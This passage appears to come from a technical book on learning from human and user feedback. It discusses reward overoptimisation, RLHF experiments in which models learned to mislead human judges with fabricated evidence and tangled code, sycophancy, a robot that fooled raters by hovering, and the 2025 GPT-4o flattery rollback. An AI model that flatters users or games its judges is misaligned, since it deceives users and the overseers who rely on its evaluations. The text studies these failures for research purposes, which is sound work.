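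The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If the rater prefers B in 60% of direct comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model puts the two rewards 0.41 apart. With a weight of 0.1, the faithful translation then has a probability of about 2% instead of 27%.

The penalty preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with equal rewards. Translation C is fluent and correct, and the rater approves it as often as B. If the starting model produces A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then B stays one and a half times as probable as C whatever the penalty's weight. As the weight falls, A disappears, and B approaches 60% and C 40%. The share of translations with the meaning reversed doubles, but the rater notices only that the translations have become more fluent.

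### Overoptimisation with a simulated judge

Overoptimisation is easiest to measure when true quality has a numerical score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They also used it to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

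They then optimised language models against the smaller networks in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With both methods, true quality rose at first and later fell, while the learned reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality closely followed

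best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

Here a sets how quickly quality rises, and b sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it for n up to 60,000.

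Larger reward networks lost less to overoptimisation. More data also helped, although networks trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy.

In these experiments, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues instead that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation even when the policy has moved the same distance, though it requires more training steps.

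The KL divergence is also a poor measure of harm. In best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 nats for the best of four outputs and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If a policy at first produces A and B equally often and ends up always producing the mistranslation, its KL divergence from the starting policy is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

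Random error in the reward does not explain why quality falls. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing outputs with high scores then favors both higher quality and errors that raise the score, so each extra point of learned reward still brings half a point of quality on average. For quality to fall, the network must be wrong in a particular direction about the outputs that training reaches. Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then rewards answers far longer than anyone wants.

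Newer work has found similar curves for *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward network. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers. Correcting for answer length did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

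Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters, reward networks with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly as

√min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify moving only about 2.3 nats further. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on improvement by about a third. The law also held when the judge's answers contained random errors.

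### What a simulated judge leaves out

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the model that labels the data also defines true quality, so the labels may be noisy but cannot be systematically wrong. Gao and colleagues state that their results leave out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. This gap includes cases where labellers choose an option that only appears to be what they want.

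The remedy depends on whether the reward network or the judge is wrong. If only the network is wrong, fresh judgements of the policy's latest outputs will expose the error. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new labels in k rounds instead of one raises final quality by b × d × log k. But a judge who cannot detect the error will approve it again. The new labels could even make things worse by making the network more certain about outputs whose scores were previously guesses.

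Engineers often check for reward exploitation by splitting their comparisons in half, training one reward network on each half, and optimising the policy against the first while watching its score from the second. If the scores diverge, the policy is exploiting a quirk of the first network. Like the ensembles described earlier, this check cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share, because both networks learn it.

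The curves also come from models that could not deliberately manipulate a reward network. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could, which is a good reason not to extend the 2022 curves to current systems.

### Judges fooled by appearances

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the earliest well-known case with human judges. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The people comparing clips could not judge depth from a single viewpoint, so they approved the behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to depth.

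The robot could learn to hover in front of the object without any intention to deceive, because hovering earned approval and was presumably easier than grasping. The fix worked because someone who knew what a grasp was had noticed that the robot was only hovering and could make this visible to the judges.

A milder form of the problem appeared in language models soon afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers considered fairly poor. The labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the model learned to copy. In their own project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked the labellers' work. These labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with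 one another (73%). The labellers could read the posts, so instruction was enough to bring their judgments into line with the researchers'.

### A test with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong outputs harder for people to spot. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, both now several generations old. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. They checked the answers against an answer key and counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

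For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one reward network on people's judgements of answers and arguments from the same task, and another on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between replies from two models. They did not have enough human judgements of programs to fit a network, so they used a rule that gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, human judges had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's scores correlated with people's judgements (0.59) nearly as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

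Then people judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training. For the questions, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which outputs came from the trained model. They were better placed than the English-only rater, since they could have found the errors with more time, and those who judged the programs were not lay judges of Python.

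| | Questions, reward from task judgements | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs, reward from two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's abstract are percentage-point increases in the false positive rate, for the first and third columns. In both cases, judges accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs than before training. The rate covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems it failed. In the first column, the judges ended up doing worse than random guessing.

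Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The judges also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The judges' comments suggest that training made arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Before training, such an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, one judge gave made-up economic statistics as the reason for agreeing with an argument about open-access publishing. The wrong programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on running tests, and the programs often passed all three to five tests a judge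 had written. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but all of the judge's, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the judge's first one.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards for true correctness, based on the answer key and the full set of tests. The models got better at the tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

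### What the reward network had to go on

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the training on questions and found that the reward networks received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The networks could therefore reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the passage. The original paper's appendix lists the inputs of the network trained on task judgements without the passage, but the main text does not discuss the consequences.

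The policy also had little information to work from. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and when Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified about 87% as lacking enough information to settle the question. The original model chose the right answer about 52% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, about what guessing between two options would give. A policy that lacks the information to find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

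Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. With the original set-up, the learned reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, much as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave both the policy and the reward network the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and changed the reward network's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

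Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model and instructions with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the passage explains most of the improvement, while the small decline in the original experiment may have depended on the older model or its instructions. They could do only a few runs and did not repeat the experiment with the other reward network. They also used no human judges, so it is unknown whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors easier to spot.

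Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in an earlier version of it, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that people with limited time cannot check a long document either, so withholding the passage from the reward network imitates realistic supervision. They add that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they never set out to produce deception. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

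The first argument has some merit. A reward network without the passage is much like a rater who cannot read the German, and many real judges never open the source. But the argument does not justify withholding most of the passage from the policy, which then could not have learned to answer correctly under any reward. The paper also presents its set-up as standard practice. The question-answering experiment shows that when the policy cannot find the correct answer and the reward cannot check it, the policy learns arguments that mislead people who do have the passage. The experiment gives a poor estimate of how often this happens when the policy has the information it needs.

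The evidence from the programming experiment is stronger. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on the programs may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The main reservation is that although people were fooled by the model's programs after training, the reward used to train it came from a rule rather than from human judgements of programs.

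### Telling people what they want to hear

A judge's own opinion can bias approval in the same way as a liking for fluent English. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. As an invented example, suppose users state a mistaken belief about a tax rule, and the starting model corrects them 80% of the time. The users approve 80% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of the corrections. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of a correction fall from 4 to 4 × exp(−2), or about 0.54, so the best policy corrects them 35% of the time.

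Sycophancy can also arise when the judges know the subject. If users are usually right when they state a view, agreeing with them is usually correct, and a reward network may learn to reward agreement itself. Judges who share the users' mistakes strengthen this pattern because they also approve agreement when the users are wrong.

The early experiments show that models can learn sycophancy and that people can fall for deliberate deception, but most do not show that ordinary training produces sycophancy that fools people. Wen and colleagues treat *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, as the closest forerunner of their own work. In that paper, a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. The main experiments used ordinary prompts, but when the researchers tested whether people were misled, they prompted the model to deceive them.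 In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study, Denison and colleagues designed the rewards to encourage flattery and similar behaviour, and did not test whether the results misled anyone.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from their users' feedback, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering. But they think paid annotators are an importantly different case. One likely reason is that annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers to their own and may already have an opinion about what the answer should be.

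## Does feedback from ordinary users improve deployed systems?

Ordinary users react to a product constantly, and the company can record those reactions at almost no cost. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a translation system using about 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles from eBay. The ratings were worthless as a training signal, but shoppers' search queries were of some use.

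### Star ratings on eBay

The ratings covered 69,412 titles machine-translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered over a title saw the English original and could rate the translation out of five stars. More than half of the titles averaged five stars.

Kreutzer and colleagues first used the ratings as rewards. The system's BLEU score was 28.4 before training and 28.2 afterwards, and training on randomised ratings also gave 28.2. They then trained the system to imitate only the five-star translations, and the score rose to 34.4. But imitating a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and imitating every translation gave 34.5. These three scores do not differ significantly. The system had never been trained on product titles before, so the gain came from the examples themselves rather than the ratings.

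To find out what was wrong with the ratings, the researchers asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to the title of a listing for bean seeds, and the experts gave it 4.7. Nobody had told shoppers what the stars meant, and they may have been rating the picture, the product or the whole purchase. The experts hardly agreed with one another either (a kappa of 0.12). Most titles are strings of keywords, which makes it hard to say what a good translation would be. In the controlled rating study described earlier, bilingual students judged whole sentences and their ratings did help, so the failure on eBay does not show that star ratings are useless in general.

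### The words in the search box

When a shopper on eBay searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the site recorded the query and the title together. Kreutzer and colleagues had 164,065 such records. They gave each word of a new translation a reward of 1 if it appeared in the shopper's query, allowing for small differences in spelling, and 0 otherwise.

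One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), and the site returned a title that used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The reward favours "candado", the shopper's word. Used alone, it would also favour titles containing only the query, so the researchers combined it with imitation of the recorded translations.

Imitation alone raised BLEU from 28.4 to 34.4, and adding the search reward raised it only to 34.5. The reward had a larger effect on the share of query words that reappeared in the title, which rose from 63% to 68%, though this measure is close to what the reward directly trained the system to improve.

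Search queries probably worked as feedback because they showed what shoppers call the product, not their opinions of the translation. Shoppers typed them to find something, before they saw any title. For the same reason, the queries can't show whether the rest of the title is right, such as whether "battery not included" has lost its "not".

### Who reacts, and to what

Chatbots and writing assistants receive several kinds of reaction, and each comes from a different selection of users.

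| Reaction | What it reveals | Who tends to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | Whether the user was pleased, without the reason | The small share who bother, often at an emotional moment |
| Edit of a draft | The words the user wanted instead | People who can write the better version themselves |
| Rephrased request | That the answer missed something, or that the first request was unclear | People who still expect the system to succeed |
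| Complaint or correction | What the user believes is wrong | People who noticed a problem |
| Continued use | That the product is worth coming back to, for whatever reason | Everyone who stays; those who leave rarely say why |

An edit is the most informative of these kinds of feedback because it amounts to a demonstration, but it is also the hardest for a lay user to supply. Someone who asked for a contract because they cannot write one will correct the names and dates and leave the clauses alone, which makes it look as if they approved the clauses.

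Chatbot users retry a request far more often than they praise an answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It labeled 26.5% of the messages as new attempts at the same request with some feedback or clarification, 4.8% as plain repeats and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts with feedback. These later messages come only from people who persisted, so a log contains many more corrections from patient users than from those who gave up after one bad answer.

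The effect of this selection on training is easiest to see by splitting the chance of a positive reaction in two:

P(reaction | output) = P(pleased | output) × P(reacts | pleased, output)

If pleased users react equally often to every kind of output, hearing from only some of them leaves less data but keeps the outputs in the right order. If they react more often to some kinds than to others, a policy can get more reactions without pleasing users more. On social media, for example, likes depend on how many followers the poster has. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a prototype that subtracts each poster's usual score before training. This adjusts for audience size but not for people's tendency to click on some kinds of post more than others.

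### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's chatbot let users attach a heart to a reply, and they did so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a network on a million replies, with and without hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a mixture of three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

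| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is only just significant. The paper's introduction says that the 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

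Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data, so the model learned to say goodbye. It answered one greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the formula, saying goodbye raises the second factor. The hearts also came disproportionately from conversations about companionship and relationships, and the model's tone became more cheerful everywhere. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, of whom 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. The two products have different users, but the contrast suggests that people who press a heart can differ considerably from people who don't.

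Users whose first day included a larger share of hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But the network was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores because users seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little effect, and relied on the separate safety reward to offset them.

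### Learning from the user's next message

A message such as "I asked for a table" contains more information than a heart reaction, and two recent methods train on such messages directly. Jin and colleagues show a model its unsatisfactory reply and the user's next message, and have it write a revision. They then train the model on the pair of replies, with the revision marked as preferred. During training, the model also sees a summary of that user's past conversations.

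A language model compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original replies. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. But a model trained on fresh answers, written without seeing the user's feedback, won 46.3%. About 14 points of the 20-point gain therefore did not depend on the feedback.

The gain also depended on a filter. It shrank to 2.5 points when Jin and colleagues kept all the revisions instead of selecting prompts and discarding revisions that a reward network scored below the original. Another weakness is that they had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the data with Llama's, so the users' complaints were about answers the model was never given. Ten people preferred the trained model to the starting one about 73% of the time, which confirms that the model improved but doesn't show why.

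Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without revisions and reward networks. They rely on the fact that a language model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The program computes the probability of each word of the answer twice, with and without the next message in view, and uses the difference in logarithms as that word's advantage:

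Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Given the objection as context, the model assigns lower probabilities to the words after "YES". If the probability of one of them falls from 50% to 5%, its advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3, and a policy-gradient update makes the word less probable next time. If the user's next message is about an unrelated subject, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

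Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 exchanges. The conversations came from a subset of roughly 3% of WildChat, chosen to favour those in which users showed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections. They also repeated the training for one model with randomly chosen conversations. In the table, AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge general answers, IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed explicit instructions, and Arena-Hard consists of difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and code.

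| Model and conversations | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Nearly all the scores rose, though most of the gains were small. The IFEval gains do not depend on a language model's judgment. Copying the recorded answers does not explain the gains either, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Training on next messages taken from the wrong conversations would be a stricter check, like the randomised ratings on eBay. The recorded answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so here too users were complaining about the mistakes of a model other than the one being trained. A company that trained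 on its own model's conversations might do better.

The method adapted quickly to individual simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its starting version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's own hidden reward, apart from a normalising term. That is desirable for tone and format. But if a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, and the model is inclined to give way, the method lowers the probability of the correct words. They also warn that the method does not distinguish well-meant signals from attempts to push a model towards unsafe behaviour.

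### Is the feedback poor, or the test?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, report that using the content of users' feedback improved performance on short benchmark questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such disappointing results come from how researchers measure improvement.

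Researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model insert four kinds of error, one at a time, producing 2,000 faulty answers. One kind omits something crucial, as when a command that should delete inactive accounts from a database loses the condition and deletes every account. That model also wrote feedback of the sort a user might give. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. The researchers did the same with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

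A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had solved the problem described in the feedback. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column is limited to cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem.

| Data and reviser | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Judge preferred the solved answer |
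|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real feedback, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For the small model on planted errors, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% instead, but the gain is large either way.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was worse at judging the small model's revisions when it needed feedback to fix the error itself. It picked the corrected answer 72% of the time in those cases, compared with 88% when it could have fixed the error without help. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which may have appealed to the judge.

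If this is right, a filter like the one Jin and colleagues used could discard some of the most valuable revisions, because the reward network would not detect corrections that only the user's message made possible. The filter clearly improved their results overall, but those results also relied on a language model's judgements.

The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong because the feedback was correct by design and a human check agreed well with the program's verdicts (kappa of 0.81). On real feedback, the kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% figure is unreliable. A revision also counted as solving the problem if it did what the user asked, so if the user was wrong, the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer. The study did not train any model on the feedback.

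The results give an idea of how much useful information a thumbs-down leaves out. On planted errors, the share solved rose by 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one when feedback explained the correction. It rose by 6 and 17 points when feedback only identified the problem, and by 3 and 10 when feedback said only that the answer was wrong, as a thumbs-down does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

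OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt by 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls this an early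 assessment and does not disclose how much weight the user feedback had, so on this account the feedback is a likely contributor but not the sole cause.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

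The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumb ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, much the same reactions that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to earn approval by agreeing with users will do well on a test that measures approval. Han and colleagues' network predicted changes in hearts across ten earlier models with a correlation of 0.95, but they advise using it to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

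OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even minor updates with their known limitations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change should help with flattery that people tire of, but it will do less about flattery that keeps them coming back. Long-term use is also hard to trace to particular answers, as Han and colleagues found when they considered retention as a training signal.

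### What users know, and when they find out

Users know what they want an answer for, but a hired judge can know this only if the user has said so. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. An annotator would have had no reason to mark the first recipe down. The researchers' program set aside about half of the real feedback as applying only to the person who gave it. Such feedback is of little use for a model that serves everyone, but training a personal reward network requires it.

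Users' advantage in judging whether an answer is true depends on how soon they can find out. A programmer can run a program and report the error message within a minute, but someone who relies on a mistranslated warranty finds out when the battery fails, long after leaving the page where they could rate the translation.

The table uses invented figures to show the reactions each answer would get from 1,000 users. Suppose 2% of users who believe an answer press thumbs up, and 10% of those who know it is wrong press thumbs down. While the conversation is still open, 60% of users discover a mistake in an answer to a programming question, and 2% discover one in an answer to a tax question. A friendlier tone raises the share of users who press thumbs up, among those who believe the answer, from 2% to 3%.

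| | Correct, plain | Wrong, plain | Wrong, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 20 up, 0 down | 8 up, 60 down | 12 up, 60 down |
| Tax | 20 up, 0 down | 20 up, 2 down | 29 up, 2 down |

If a thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1, training on these reactions would steer the model towards correct programs, but on tax questions it would favour the friendly wrong answer over the plain correct one.

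## Can a learner correct for unreliable judges?

If an engineer knows how often a judge's approvals and disapprovals are wrong, a short calculation can recover the correct average reward. These error rates are usually unknown, so the learner has to estimate them from the judgements themselves or give doubtful judgements less weight in training.

### When the error rates are known

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a corrected one. Let e₊ be the chance that a judge rejects a good output, and e₋ the chance that the judge approves a bad one. If good outputs deserve 1 and bad ones 0, the corrected reward is

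(observed reward − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose the judge is wrong about 30% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. The correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75, and an observed reward of 0 to −0.3 / 0.4, or −0.75. The corrected reward then averages 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75, or 1, for a good output and 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75, or 0, for a bad one. The correction makes differences between observed rewards 2.5 times larger, so it multiplies their variance by 6.25. At an error rate of 45% it would multiply the variance by 100, and at 50% the formula divides by zero.

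The correction divides by J, which in Rad and colleagues' theory is the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad outputs. If J is positive and the same error rates apply to every output, the correction only changes the baseline and step size of a policy gradient. Without it, the policy would learn the same thing more slowly. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction, which may partly explain why correcting for known error rates didn't help in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

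The correction matters much more when errors change which behaviour earns the most. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a program balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point per step, for up to 200 steps. The researchers changed 70% of these rewards to −1. This made the average observed reward −0.4 per step, so dropping the pole quickly gave a higher total than balancing it. Five algorithms averaged scores between 12 and 57 when trained on the observed rewards, and between 87 and 195 when trained on the corrected rewards. All the errors were artificial, and no people gave feedback.

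In principle, the same formula can reverse a systematic error. The English-only rater approves 60% of translations like A (stiff but faithful) and 70% of translations like B (fluent but missing the "not"). This makes e₊ 0.4, e₋ 0.7 and the denominator −0.1, so an approval counts as −3 and a disapproval as 7. A then averages 1 and B averages 0, as they should, but the variance is 100 times larger.

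But this correction gives the wrong value to translation C, which is fluent and correct. The rater approves C 70% of the time, so its corrected average is 0, the same as B's. The formula assumes the rater rejects all good outputs equally often, but this one rejects A more often than C. If the policy produces only B and C, the formula's denominator is 0 and no correction is possible.

An engineer also has to estimate the judges' error rates. Even if a bilingual expert identified 100 translations of each kind, the measured gap could still have the wrong sign by chance, which would reverse the rewards.

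Wang and colleagues also tried estimating the error rates without an expert. Their program collects many observed rewards for the same action in the same situation, treats the most common one as true, and counts how often the others differ from it. With 30% of rewards wrong, this raised scores on five Atari games by 81% on average, although two games showed no gain. In the pole-balancing test with 70% errors, estimated rates worked almost as well as the true ones. The voting rule alone cannot explain that result, because the most common reward should be the wrong one when most observed rewards are wrong.

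### Learning how reliable each judge is

A single pair of error rates cannot describe judges who differ in skill. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing any right answers. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each judge's error rates against these guesses, then revises the guesses by using those rates to weight the judges' votes. It repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing.

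If judges make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, the weights follow the same rule as the Advise algorithm described earlier. A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of an answer by 9, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five 60% judges who agree multiply the odds by only 7.6, so the single 90% judge outweighs them. According to *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026), later methods also estimated how difficult each item was, or trained a classifier while estimating the judges' error rates.

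Pooling votes requires several judgements of the same item, which many products never collect. REALM can work with one label per item, as long as it knows who gave each label. It assumes that judge i gives label y with probability

βᵢ × P(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Here P(y) is the model's own probability for the label, K is the number of possible labels, and βᵢ is the judge's reliability, between 0 and 1. With two labels and a reliability of 0.9 for every judge, the formula makes the same allowance for random answers as Christiano and colleagues did. REALM learns a separate reliability for each judge by adjusting the reliabilities and the model together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

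A label from a judge with low reliability has little effect on the model, particularly if the model assigns that label a low probability. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the chosen one a probability of 10%. The label keeps 78% of its usual influence if the judge's reliability is 0.9, but only 4% if it is 0.1.

In tests with three simulated judges, REALM always ranked them correctly by reliability without seeing any right answers. With five or ten judges, its rankings had a correlation of 0.82 to 1 with the true rankings. For a judge who was right 90% of the time, REALM estimated a reliability of 0.81 to 0.99 on questions with three to five options, but only 0.28 to 0.44 on questions with two. This weakness matters for human feedback because thumbs up or down ratings and most comparisons have two options.

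Ghiasvand and colleagues also used four datasets labelled by real workers. In three of them, workers who varied widely in accuracy judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, how toxic Wikipedia comments were, and whether sentences from film reviews were positive. In the fourth, trained raters who differed little in quality labelled emotions in Reddit comments. The table gives the test accuracy of a language model with 250 million parameters.

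| Training method | Personal attacks | Toxicity | Film reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item, ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% | 62.1% |
| One label per item, REALM | 92.4% | 67.8% | 87.0% | 62.5% |
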